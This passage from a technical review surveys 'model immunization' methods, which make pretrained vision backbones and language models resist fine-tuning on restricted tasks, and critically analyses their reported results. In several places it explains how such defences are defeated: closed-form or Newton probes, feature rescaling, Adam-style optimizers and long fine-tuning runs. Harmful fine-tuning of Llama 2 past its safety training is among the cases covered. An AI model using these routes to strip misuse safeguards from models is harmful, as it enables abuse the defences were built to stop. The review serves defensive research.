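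Zheng, Bai and colleagues then turned the ten MNIST digits into ten binary classification tasks and tested all 90 pairings of one restricted and one permitted task. Their method succeeded on all 90, with an average RIR of 70. Direct optimisation had almost the same average but failed on 32 pairs, and its results varied much more between runs. Using $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone failed on every pair because it made both tasks harder.

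#### Deep backbones

The theory covers only linear extractors, but the penalties can also be applied to the features of a deep network. Zheng, Bai and colleagues altered the last two convolutional blocks of a ResNet18 and the last block of a vision transformer (ViT), both pretrained on ImageNet, which was also the permitted task. The restricted task was either Stanford Cars, with 196 car models, or Country211, which involves identifying the country shown in a picture. In these tests, the RIR compares the altered backbone with the original one instead of with the raw inputs.

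| Backbone | Restricted task | Restricted condition number | Permitted condition number | RIR | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Cars | × 2.39 | × 0.70 | 3.47 | 68.24% → 62.36% |
| ResNet18 | Country211 | × 3.29 | × 0.40 | 8.71 | 68.24% → 65.01% |
| ViT | Cars | × 7.95 | × 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.78% → 82.79% |
| ViT | Country211 | × 20.89 | × 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.78% → 83.17% |

(Each figure is an average, so the RIR doesn't always equal the quotient of the two columns before it.)

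The accuracy changes may come from the extra training that all the methods involve rather than from the immunization itself. On ResNet18 with Cars, ImageNet accuracy fell to about 64% even under three comparison methods that hardly immunized the backbone, so most of the loss probably comes from the extra training. The small gains on ViT may also come from this training, since ImageNet accuracy rose slightly under most of the comparison methods too.

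The slowdowns are modest. If training time grows in proportion to the condition number, a probe for car models on ResNet18 needs about 2.4 times as many steps, and the largest slowdown in the table is about 21-fold. Even the largest slowdown may not matter, because probes train so quickly. Bensaid and colleagues report a training time of 0.1 seconds, which a 21-fold slowdown would raise to only about two seconds.

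The effect on accuracy is also moderate for ResNet18. Li and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on Stanford Cars, averaged over training, fell from 28.3% to 22.7%.

### Information removed and information slow to reach

An invertible extractor removes no information. Suppose the best probe on the original inputs has weights $v$. Then the weights $\theta^{-1}v$ give the same predictions on the altered features, because $X\theta\theta^{-1}v = Xv$. In the worked example, the extractor doubles the first feature, so the user only has to halve the weight on that feature.

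Zheng, Bai and colleagues point this out for the permitted task, where it ensures that immunization does not reduce accuracy. They do not discuss the restricted task, but the same algebra applies. The best linear probe for a restricted class is exactly as good as before, so the defence works only if the user has trouble finding that probe.

A user can find it without taking many small steps. With squared error and enough data, a formula gives the best weights directly:

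$$w^* = (\theta^\top K\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top X^\top y$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ is then $x^\top\theta w^* = x^\top K^{-1}X^\top y$, which does not depend on $\theta$. With the 512 features of a ResNet18, computing it means solving 512 linear equations, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. Probes more often minimise cross-entropy, which has no closed-form solution but can be minimised with Newton's method. Because Newton's method rescales each step by the Hessian, an invertible linear change of the features does not affect it either.

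Rescaling the features would also work. In the example, the first restricted feature now has four times the spread of the second. Dividing each feature by its spread, as many people routinely do before fitting a linear model, brings the condition number back to 1. In general, the user would first have to rotate the features so that they are uncorrelated. Even changing the optimizer helps, as Li and colleagues found when they trained the probe with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

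Plain gradient descent may not be slow either, because the condition number describes the worst case. Suppose only the first feature, which is the steep direction in the example, distinguishes two restricted classes. Gradient descent with a step size of 1/16 then finds the right weight in one step. The 36 steps are necessary only if the classes differ on the second feature. The defender's penalty ignores the labels, so it doesn't ensure that the slow directions are the ones the user needs.

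Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, raise the related objection that the bound gives only a minimum rate at which the error falls, so a large condition number allows slow learning but does not guarantee it. They derive bounds in both directions and show that the size of the gradients matters too. In their own method, they therefore also try to place the model on a plateau, where a small step changes the restricted loss only slightly.

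Nguyen and colleagues tested the two ideas on the language model Llama 2 by fine-tuning it on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. With ordinary safety training, 23.9% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful. Raising the condition number reduced this only to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%. When the user trained only on harmful examples, the rate under the combined method was 1.0% after five passes through the data, 27.5% after 20, and 52.5% after 100. They conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

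A deep backbone complicates the argument, because its altered features are not an invertible linear transformation of the original ones. Retraining the last blocks might destroy some information about restricted classes as well as making the rest slow to learn. The flower results from Li and colleagues suggest that little was lost, since the altered backbone caught up with the original after 50 passes. Solving for the best probe on both backbones would test this more directly. The alteration only delays the user if the accuracies match, but if the altered backbone remains worse with plenty of data, some of the information is gone or can no longer be read out linearly.

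The distinction is also less clear at extreme settings. Shrinking a feature to zero removes its information, as erasure does, and a feature far smaller than the others may be lost to rounding error. Increases of 2 to 21 times in the condition number are unlikely to be nearly that extreme.

Delay may still help against people who would misuse a model casually or by accident. But Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a determined user can undo a broad class of defences based on slowing training, with a linear increase in the model's size.

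### Very few images and regularization

The argument that the user loses nothing depends on the user having plenty of data. With few images, the extractor can change both how long training takes and which probe the user ends up with. The papers on this method don't examine that case, but simple examples show what can happen.

In a 5-way 5-shot task with a ResNet18's 512 features, many different probes fit the 25 support images perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. Suppose a user has a single image with inputs (1, 1) and wants the probe to output 1. Without the extractor, the smallest weights that work are (0.5, 0.5), so both inputs count equally. The extractor doubles the first input, which turns the image into (2, 1) and changes the smallest weights to (0.4, 0.2). This is equivalent to using weights of (0.8, 0.2) on the original inputs,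 so the first input now counts four times as much as the second.

This probe will do worse on new images if the restricted class differs from others mainly on the second input. Longer training will not help, because the probe already fits its only example. The probe will do better than before if the class differs on the first input instead. The alteration could therefore hinder a few-shot user more than the invertibility argument suggests, or it could help that user.

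Regularization has a similar effect even when there are enough images. With a penalty of $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ added to the squared error, the probe keeps a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the best weight in a direction with curvature $s$. Suppose the defender halves the second feature instead of doubling the first. The restricted condition number is again 16, but the curvature in the second direction falls from 1 to 0.25. With $\lambda = 1$, the share of the weight the probe keeps in that direction falls from 50% to 20%. The user can restore it to 50% by reducing $\lambda$ to 0.25. Users normally choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on spare labelled images, but a user with five images per class has few to spare.

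Rescaling the features is harder with few images too, because 25 images show how the features vary in at most 25 directions. But rescaling needs no labels, so a user who can collect similar unlabelled images could still do it.

The prototype classifier learns only by averaging the support features, so a large condition number cannot slow it down. But it classifies by distance, so when the defender stretches a feature, chance differences between the support images on that feature count for more. This could lower accuracy noticeably with one or two images per class, but the effect shrinks with more images because the averages become more reliable.

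The mix of classes matters as well. The defender makes the restricted images ill-conditioned as a group, but someone building a rifle detector would train on rifles and other objects together. In the worked example, a user with equal numbers of restricted and permitted images has a combined covariance proportional to

$$\theta^\top (K_R + K_P)\,\theta = \begin{pmatrix}20&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Its condition number is 4, compared with 16 for the restricted images alone. So in this example, the method protects less well against detecting a restricted class than against telling restricted classes apart.

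The published results give little evidence of how these effects balance out. To save memory, Zheng, Bai and colleagues estimated the condition numbers of the deep backbones from random groups of 100 images, fewer than the 512 or 768 features. Their ratios therefore describe problems in which many probes fit the data equally well and training speed only partly determines accuracy. A few-shot test would need to measure accuracy on new images, using about five labelled images per class and the best regularization for each backbone.

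## Training the backbone against a simulated few-shot learner

Erasure and ill-conditioned features work best against a user who leaves the backbone frozen. A user who trains the backbone's weights can rebuild what the defender removed, so the defender has to anticipate that training. The defender can do this by simulated adaptation, which means running a few-shot learner inside the defender's training loop, measuring how well it learned the restricted classes, and adjusting the backbone so that the next run learns them less well. Zheng and colleagues took this approach in Learning to Obstruct (LTO), which modifies a method that other researchers designed to make models easy to adapt.

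### MAML, or how to train a good starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced that method, known as MAML. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss at its current weights. MAML lowers the loss that the model will have after it has trained briefly on a new task. With one gradient step of size $\eta$ on task $i$, the adapted weights and the objective are

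$$\theta'_i = \theta - \eta\nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

The inner loop takes the step from $\theta$ to $\theta'_i$ on a few labelled examples. The outer loop then measures the loss at $\theta'_i$ on fresh examples of the same task and changes $\theta$, the starting point, to reduce it. By the chain rule, the gradient for the starting point is

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta'_i) = (I - \eta H_i)\,\nabla L_i(\theta'_i)$$

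where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the inner loss at $\theta$. Computing the Hessian term takes an extra backward pass through the network. Finn and colleagues found that they could leave it out at almost no cost: on 5-way 1-shot tasks from miniImageNet, accuracy was 48.1% without it and 48.7% with it, and the network computations ran about a third faster.

A small experiment with sine waves shows how the starting point matters. Each task was to fit a wave with its own height and phase from a few points. A network trained on many different waves had seen contradictory targets for the same input, and it could not adapt to a new wave from so few points. A network trained with MAML could adapt from five. It also kept improving with further gradient steps, although Finn and colleagues had trained it to do well after only one. A defender can practically simulate only a short period of training, but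 the user may train for much longer, so the defender has to hope that the backbone's resistance to learning also lasts beyond the simulated steps.

Finn and colleagues describe a good starting point as one where the loss on new tasks is very sensitive to the weights, so that a small change to them brings a large improvement. A defender wants a starting point where small changes bring little improvement on restricted classes.

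### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, were the first in this line of work to turn meta-learning against the user. They call the goal task blocking. A model blocks a harmful task if someone who wants to learn that task would do as well to start from random weights. To make this precise, let $M$ be the accuracy or other score that a user reaches, $D_n$ a dataset of $n$ examples, and $f$ a way of adapting the model. The benefit of starting from weights $\theta$ is then

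$$E_n(\theta) = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta_{\text{random}}, D_n)\big)$$

The user gets to pick the best $f$ in both cases, within the same budget for trying things out. Blocking succeeds if the benefit is zero or negative. (A second version of the definition concerns the computation saved by using the model, but Henderson and colleagues did not test it.)

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps and measures the loss on that task after each one. It then changes the original weights to raise the average of those losses while lowering the loss on a desired task. The algorithm also strengthens the simulated adversary by training the adversary's starting head and learning rate to minimize the loss on the harmful task.

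In a two-class task, a model could reach a very high loss by always giving the wrong answer, but this would be a false success because a user could undo it by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore finds the best linear correction of the adversary's outputs before measuring the loss, which reverses any such swap.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, using short biographies like those in the erasure experiments. The harmful task was identifying the person's gender, and the desired task was identifying their profession. The researchers first had to replace all pronouns with "they" and "their", because with the original biographies a randomly initialised model reached over 90% accuracy on gender from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage that a defence could remove.

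After 50,000 steps of MLAC, each adversary ran 50 fine-tuning trials on the blocked model with different learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of steps and choices of frozen layers, and could even select the best trial on the full evaluation set. This search was repeated six times. The blocked model learned gender about as well as a randomly initialised one, whatever the amount of data. An earlier method, which makes features uninformative to a trained head without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect once the adversary had fine-tuned the model. Simulating 16 steps was enough to give near-random results, even though the adversaries trained for up to 1,000.

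This is a strong result on a small problem. The adversaries used only ordinary fine-tuning, and Henderson and colleagues left adapters and similar methods for later work. The blocked model learned professions, the desired task, from a few examples even better than the original BERT-tiny did, but only because it had already been trained on them directly. Henderson and colleagues did not measure whether it could still learn other benign tasks, as a publisher of a shared backbone would need it to.

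The method was also hard to scale up to large language models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) adapted it as a baseline, but training diverged under a variety of settings, so the researchers capped the adversary's loss. Even with the cap, resistance varied between the dangerous subjects they tested, and the models lost too much general ability.

### The objective of Learning to Obstruct

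LTO applies the same idea to few-shot image classification. MLAC measures performance on the desired task with the unadapted weights, whereas LTO measures performance on both restricted and permitted classes after the learner has trained. LTO is therefore meant to preserve the ability to *learn* permitted classes.

For each simulated task, the defender divides the images into two parts. The few-shot learner $F$ trains on $D_{\text{learn}}$, and the defender scores the result on $D_{\text{score}}$. If $\theta$ are the backbone's weights and $\phi$ those of the head, the objective is

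$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{permitted}}(\tilde\theta, \tilde\phi;\, D_{\text{score}}) - L_{\text{restricted}}(\tilde\theta, \tilde\phi;\, D_{\text{score}})\right], \qquad (\tilde\theta, \tilde\phi) = F(\theta, \phi;\, D_{\text{learn}})$$

The average is over simulated tasks, and the two losses differ only in which query images they include. The defender controls $\theta$ but is judged on $\tilde\theta$, the learner's final weights.

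### Steep and flat starting points

An invented example shows why this differs from simply making the released backbone bad at the restricted classes. Suppose the learner can change a single weight $w$ and takes gradient steps of size 0.25 on a 5-way task. The defender is choosing between two backbones:

- On the steep backbone, the restricted loss is $w^2$ and training starts at $w = 3$. The starting loss is 9 and the slope is 6.
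- On the flat backbone, the starting loss is 1.61 and the slope is 0.1 throughout.

A classifier that gives all five classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 1.61. A loss of 9 is far worse than guessing, since the classifier gives the correct class a probability of about 0.0001. If we compare the backbones before any training, the steep one looks like a much better defence.

Each step halves $w$ on the steep backbone but lowers the loss by only $0.25 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0025$ on the flat one.

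| Learner's steps | Loss on the steep backbone | Loss on the flat backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.56 |

The user of the steep backbone has a good classifier after three steps, while the user of the flat one is still more or less guessing after 20.

The simulation also changes the defender's incentives in this example. Moving the steep starting point from $w = 3$ to $w = 4$ raises the initial loss from 9 to 16. After three steps, the loss is $w^2/64$, so the same move raises it only from 0.14 to 0.25. A defender who looks at the initial loss would keep pushing $w$ outward, but one who looks at the loss after three steps would see that this achieves almost nothing and would look for a flatter place.

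How flat the slope must be depends on the simulated learner. A user who takes steps 100 times as long would get as far along that slope in one step as the simulated learner does in 100.

### The training loop

LTO searches for such a starting point by gradient descent. For ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, Zheng and colleagues start from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and proceed as follows:

1. **Sample tasks.** Draw a batch of 20 tasks, each with one restricted class and four permitted ones.
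2. **Let the learner train.** Starting from the current backbone, run the few-shot learner for 20 gradient steps on the first task's $D_{\text{learn}}$.
3. **Measure the damage.** Use the adapted model to classify the query images in $D_{\text{score}}$, and compute the loss separately for permitted and restricted classes.
4. **Send the gradient back.** Work out how a small change to the *original* weights would have changed the difference between the two losses. To do this, treat the learner's 20 steps as one long computation and differentiate through it, a technique known as unrolling.
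5. **Restore the weights.** Put the backbone and head back to where they were before the learner trained, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other tasks.
6. **Update the backbone.** Add up the gradients from all 20 tasks and take one step with the original weights. Then return to step 1, for 200 rounds in total.

Without the fifth step, the learner would carry what it learned on one task into the next, and the tasks' gradients would no longer be taken with respect to the same starting point. The defender publishes the starting point and discards every adapted copy.

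Unrolling extends MAML's chain rule to several steps, multiplying the gradient by one factor of $I - \eta H$ for each step the learner took. In the steep example, each factor is 0.5, so three steps shrink the gradient eightfold, on top of the reduction from the lower loss. On the flat slope, each factor is 1, so the multiplication doesn't shrink the gradient.

Unlike the extended version of MLAC, the objective does not cap the restricted loss. In principle, the defender can keep improving the objective by making the classifier more confident in its wrong predictions on a few restricted images, which does not lower accuracy further. The defender therefore needs a stopping rule, such as the fixed permitted loss that DropRatio uses.

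### How much the simulation adds

Zheng and colleagues compared LTO with two simpler versions. One only raises the restricted loss. The other lowers the permitted loss and raises the restricted one, as LTO does, but measures both at the current weights, without letting the learner train first. The table shows the DropRatio averaged over nine ImageNet groups. DropRatio is the accuracy lost on restricted classes divided by the accuracy lost on permitted ones.

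| Few-shot learner | Restricted loss only | Both losses, no simulation | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet, 1 image per class | 1.10 | 3.77 | 4.42 |
| ProtoNet, 5 images | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| MetaOptNet, 1 image | 1.95 | 8.65 | 8.85 |
| MetaOptNet, 5 images | 1.94 | 10.11 | 13.40 |
| CLIP, basic fine-tuning, 5 images | 2.80 | 2.32 | 7.65 |
| CLIP, CoOp, 5 images | 1.19 | 2.73 | 4.58 |
| CLIP, Tip-Adapter, 5 images | 2.16 | 2.75 | 5.86 |

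Raising only the loss on restricted classes was a poor defence because, with ProtoNet, it damaged permitted classes almost as much as restricted ones. Zheng and colleagues also tried training on poisoned images of the restricted classes, but this too damaged both groups about equally.

With ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, most of the improvement came from adding the permitted loss. The simulation contributed much less, raising the average by only 2% for MetaOptNet with one image per class. It contributed far more with CLIP, where it more than tripled the ratio for basic fine-tuning.

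A likely reason is that the version without simulation already includes part of what ProtoNet and MetaOptNet do. Their losses depend on a head built from the support images, by averaging features or by fitting a support vector machine, so the defender works against a freshly built head even without simulated training. The simulation adds only 20 small updates to the backbone. CLIP's classifier instead comes from the class names, so without the simulation the defender attacks only CLIP's existing ability to recognise a class by name, which fine-tuning can repair.

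The simulation also matches the real test less closely for ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, because the simulated learner trains its weights on tasks that include a restricted class, while the later user's learner trains only on permitted classes.

The results on two other datasets only partly fit this explanation. SUN397 contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene, such as vineyards and oil refineries. The next table shows LTO's average DropRatio divided by the average without simulation, so a value of 1 means the simulation made no difference.

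| Few-shot learner | ImageNet | CIFAR100 | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet, 1 image per class | 1.2 | not tested | 1.1 |
| ProtoNet, 5 images | 1.2 | not tested | 1.1 |
| MetaOptNet, 1 image | 1.0 | not tested | 1.8 |
| MetaOptNet, 5 images | 1.3 | not tested | 3.2 |
| CLIP, basic fine-tuning | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| CLIP, CoOp | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| CLIP, Tip-Adapter | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The simulation consistently helped a lot against basic fine-tuning but only a little against ProtoNet. Its benefit against the other learners varied. On SUN397, it raised the average ratio against MetaOptNet with five images from 5.58 to 18.01, so it can help even against a learner with a freshly built head.

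The smaller differences are uncertain because the tables contain no margins of error, and because both simpler versions used the settings that Zheng and colleagues chose for LTO and might have done better with their own. The MetaOptNet ratios on ImageNet also come from a permitted loss below 2 points, perhaps because LTO's learning rate was 200 to 300 times smaller there than with ProtoNet.

#### Ratios that look like percentages

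Zheng and colleagues write that they obstructed CLIP's performance on the restricted ImageNet classes by 7.65%, 4.58% and 5.86%, but these figures are the DropRatios from the table, not drops in accuracy. With a loss of about 2 points on the permitted classes, the ratios correspond to losses of roughly 15, 9 and 12 points on the restricted classes, about twice the percentages stated.

### Differences between groups

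LTO's ratio varied widely between groups of classes. With basic fine-tuning on ImageNet, it ranged from 2.72 for clothing to 15.86 for arthropods such as crabs, beetles and spiders. With MetaOptNet and one image per class, it ranged from 1.34 for "covering" to 17.01 for vehicles. A publisher therefore can't count on getting close to the average ratio of about 8 for a particular group.

Clothing had the lowest ratio with all three CLIP learners. One plausible cause is that similar classes remain permitted when the defender restricts clothing. Sneakers, sandals, cloaks and ski masks belong to the separate "covering" group, and they probably share many features with clothing. But overlap with permitted classes can't fully explain the low ratio, because the dog group leaves dozens of other breeds permitted and had a higher ratio than clothing with all three learners.

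The spread across groups also affects how strong the evidence is that the simulation helps. The evidence is convincing with basic fine-tuning and Tip-Adapter, where LTO beat the version without simulation on all nine ImageNet groups, and with CoOp, where it did so on seven. With ProtoNet and one image per class, LTO won on only five of the nine, and most of its lead came from mammals, where it reached 7.85 and the version without simulation reached 2.21. Without mammals, LTO would average 3.99 and the other version 3.96.

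### Working with CLIP

The strengthened versions of CoOp and Tip-Adapter train CLIP's image encoder (except for its normalization layers) and the layer of the text encoder that turns words into vectors. These are also the only parts of CLIP that LTO alters, so the user's learner could, in principle, reverse every change the defender made.

The simulation had to be smaller than real few-shot training in several ways. The defender had five images per class, and in each round the simulated learner trained on one and was scored on the other four, whereas the real user trained on five. The simulated Tip-Adapter made a single pass through its images, compared with 20 in the original method. Differentiating through the text features of every class name and every prompt would have taken more memory than the graphics card had, so every four steps Zheng and colleagues picked one prompt and a random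 quarter of the classes, and sent gradients only through those.

LTO is much slower than the learners it defends against, because every update to the backbone includes a whole training run. On a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, obstructing fine-tuning on CIFAR100 took about 1,000 seconds, while the fine-tuning itself took 40. Across three learners and three datasets, Zheng and colleagues report that LTO took roughly 10 to 40 times as long as the learner's own training. The longest run, for Tip-Adapter on ImageNet, took about five and a half hours. With ProtoNet or MetaOptNet, 200 rounds took about an hour and a half.

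A publisher needs to do this training only once per release, so at this size the compute required is hardly an obstacle. A larger backbone, a longer simulated training run, or simulating several learners instead of one would require more.

The table of costs also lists average DropRatios, but these do not match the main results. For fine-tuning on ImageNet, for example, it gives 4.76, while the main table gives 7.65. For CoOp, it gives 6.92, while the main table gives 4.58. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their public code includes scripts for the CLIP experiments, which would let someone check, but it lists the ProtoNet and MetaOptNet experiments as work in progress.

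There is also little independent evidence about LTO. Li and colleagues place it in the same line of research as task blocking, but did not include it among the four methods they tested in November 2026.

### Face attributes

The last experiments test attributes instead of classes. A photograph of a face can show someone who is bald, smiling and pale at once, so each attribute needs its own yes-or-no classifier. Zheng and colleagues built these classifiers from CLIP by comparing each picture with two sentences, such as "a photo of a person with a bald head" and "a photo of a person without a bald head". They restricted one attribute at a time and used basic fine-tuning as the learner.

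The defender and the user each had a tenth of the training images in CelebA, the dataset of labelled faces. That is thousands of pictures, so this was no longer few-shot learning in the usual sense. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random picture with the attribute higher than a random picture without it. A classifier that guesses has an AUROC of 50%.

In Zheng and colleagues' illustrated example, restricting "bald" lowered its AUROC from 77% to 63%. Of two permitted attributes, one stayed at 88% and the other fell from 52% to 50%. The second was barely above chance to begin with, so its score had little room to fall. An attribute like that keeps the average permitted loss low however much the defender damages its features, which makes the ratio look better.

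LTO's ratios varied even more here than on ImageNet:

| Restricted attribute | DropRatio |
|---|---|
| Pale skin | 31.64 |
| Brown hair | 10.01 |
| No beard | 9.48 |
| Bald | 5.20 |
| Wearing hat | 4.94 |
| Young | 4.04 |
| Black hair | 2.38 |
| Smiling | 1.96 |
| Blond hair | 1.62 |
| Goatee | 1.11 |
| Gray hair | 0.08 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average of 8.04, but these eleven values average 6.59. Dividing their sum by nine, the number of groups in the ImageNet experiments, gives roughly the reported figure. The reported averages for the two simpler versions contain the same error. The corrected averages are 2.91 for raising only the restricted loss and 2.53 for using both losses without simulation, so LTO still leads. Much of LTO's average comes from pale skin, and the other ten attributes average 4.08.

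It is also unclear how much performance on permitted attributes was lost at these ratios. According to the text of the published paper, Zheng and colleagues chose the version of the model at which permitted attributes had lost about 2 points of AUROC, but the table's caption gives 5. For "no beard", a 2-point loss would mean a restricted loss of about 19 points, while a 5-point loss would mean about 47, enough to bring even a perfect classifier almost down to chance. The 2-point figure therefore seems more likely.

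Blond hair's low ratio is consistent with the difficulty of separating it from brown hair. But brown hair had one of the highest ratios, although it is presumably just as hard to separate from blond. Either restricting blond hair damaged brown hair more than the reverse, or averaging in the ten other permitted attributes diluted the damage to blond hair. A publisher who restricted brown hair because of its ratio of 10.01 would need to check blond hair separately.

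## Resisting long fine-tuning with SOPHON and CLAMP

Against ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, LTO simulates 20 gradient steps, but a real user may take thousands, and the objective doesn't cover any steps after the twentieth. In the earlier example, the flat backbone's restricted loss has a slope of 0.1 and the learner's step size is 0.25, so each step moves the weight by 0.025. Suppose the slope stays at 0.1 for a distance of 2 and then becomes steep. The simulated learner moves only 0.5 in 20 steps, so the defender would score this backbone the same as one that stays flat forever. But a user who keeps training reaches the steep part after 80 steps.

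A longer simulation would reach the steep part, but the defender has to repeat the simulation for every update of the backbone. Simulating 5,000 steps instead of 20 would take about 250 times as much computation. Short simulations sometimes suffice, as they did for Henderson and colleagues, who tested one small language model on one task.

*Representation Noising* (2024), a paper on language models, defines a viable defence as one that makes the attacker take more training steps than their budget allows. This is hard to achieve for image classifiers, because a few thousand steps on a small network take very little compute.

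### SOPHON's training loop

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) try to make fine-tuning on a restricted dataset take at least as much effort as training from scratch. They count any improvement over training from scratch as a partial success for the user.

SOPHON alternates between two kinds of update, one that suppresses simulated fine-tuning and one that reinforces the original task:

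1. **Choose a user.** Draw a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and a batch size between 50 and 250. Start from the whole current model, or from the model with a new random final layer.
2. **Simulate fine-tuning.** Train a copy on restricted images for 50 steps with the optimizer Adam. After every step, measure a suppression loss on other restricted images, and add up the 50 losses.
3. **Suppress.** Change the original weights to reduce this sum. As in the cheaper version of MAML, leave out the second derivatives.
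4. **Reinforce.** Train the original weights for one step on the original task, with ordinary cross-entropy.
5. **Repeat** 800 times.

This comes to 40,000 simulated steps on each of the three graphics cards that Deng and colleagues used. The fourth step only preserves what the model can already do. SOPHON doesn't simulate anyone learning a permitted class, whereas LTO does.

### Replacing cross-entropy

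The obvious way to suppress fine-tuning is to maximise the cross-entropy loss on restricted images, but in Deng and colleagues' experiments, training with this loss jumped abruptly or ended in numerical errors. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, which lets training settle. Maximising the loss lowers $p$, so the gradient grows, from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, and the loss has no upper limit.

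They propose two replacements, both of which the defender minimises. With $C$ classes and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$, they are

$$L_{\text{ICE}} = -\log(1-p), \qquad L_{\text{KLU}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log(C\,p_j)$$

Inverse cross-entropy (ICE) pushes the probability of the correct class toward zero. Its gradient with respect to that class's score has size $p$, so it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 over the same range. The second loss, KLU, measures how far the predictions are from giving every class the same probability. Its gradient also shrinks as the probabilities become more equal. Deng and colleagues used these losses in more than 200 training runs and saw no instability.

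ICE requires labels, so it targets one particular task, while KLU uses only the images and suppresses any classification of them. In Deng and colleagues' example, ICE could hinder classifying faces by race but preserve classification by gender, whereas KLU would hinder both.

A model trained with ICE may be confidently wrong yet still encode the right answer, a weakness Henderson and colleagues had anticipated in their own method. Some of SOPHON's results appear to show this. At the two lowest learning rates tested, accuracy on a ten-class dataset stayed at about 1%, although guessing would give 10%. A classifier can only be wrong that consistently if its outputs still contain information about the correct class. A user might recover some of that information by fitting a new head to the outputs, or even by picking the class with the lowest score.

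### How well SOPHON resisted fine-tuning

The main experiment used CAFormer, an image network trained on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The restricted dataset was CIFAR-10. The user fine-tuned for 20 passes, or 5,000 steps, 100 times as long as the simulation. The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-10. NTL is the earlier method that degrades a model without simulating fine-tuning.

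| Starting model | Train everything, keep old head | Train everything, new head | Train new head only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| NTL | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

Training from scratch reached 62.7%, so a user who knew only these three recipes would have done far better without the SOPHON model. Accuracy on ImageNette fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. The method also worked on four other network designs, where restricted accuracy was at most 18.0%, and on four other restricted datasets. On one of these, the street-view house numbers, accuracy stayed at 19.6% throughout. That is the share of test images showing the digit 1, so the network was probably giving every image the same label. Deng and colleagues describe such a model as stuck in a local optimum.

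The default user trained with momentum, a variant of gradient descent that keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier steps. Deng and colleagues also tried four other optimizers, and ran 30 more passes with the three that still seemed to be improving.

| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 passes | Original, 20 passes | SOPHON, 20 passes | SOPHON, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | not tested |
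| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.4% | not tested |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

Long fine-tuning with Adam or Adadelta reached much higher accuracy than training from scratch, so SOPHON failed by its own standard. Deng and colleagues point out that this took about ten times as much training. But 50 passes through the data is only about 12,500 steps, which is hardly a deterrent at this scale.

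SOPHON simulates fine-tuning with Adam, so the defender had prepared for that optimizer. With Adam, accuracy was still 10.0%, exactly chance, after ten passes, but it rose to 23.2% after 15 and 50.2% after 20. The defence held for thousands of steps beyond the 50 in the simulation before it failed, and a test that stopped at ten passes would have missed the failure.

The three optimizers that escaped all adapt their step sizes to past gradients, which probably explains their success. Where the loss is almost flat, the gradient is tiny, so plain gradient descent takes tiny steps. Adam divides the gradient by its recent typical size, so it can take steps of normal length even there. A defence that relies on small gradients is therefore weak against Adam.

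Whether a run escaped depended partly on luck. Adagrad's 49.8% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs must have escaped while others stayed near chance. With momentum and a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, the SOPHON model averaged 39.2% and the original 41.9%, again with very large variation. A user can train several times and keep the best result, so the average understates the risk.

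SOPHON now looks like an early attempt whose longest runs exposed a problem that later work took up. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* (2025) argues that protection based on condition numbers may not last either, and tries to limit how much the restricted loss can fall over several steps. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues go further in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (2026). They write that people who fine-tune models overcome defences that simulate only a few updates by running thousands. Their method, CLAMP, tries to limit the total gain a user can make after the simulation ends.

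### CLAMP: making each update smaller than the last

Let $T$ be the rule that turns the user's current weights $\omega$ into the weights after one more training step. The rule is a contraction if there is a number $c$ below 1 such that

$$\lVert T(\omega) - T(\omega')\rVert \leq c\,\lVert \omega - \omega'\rVert$$

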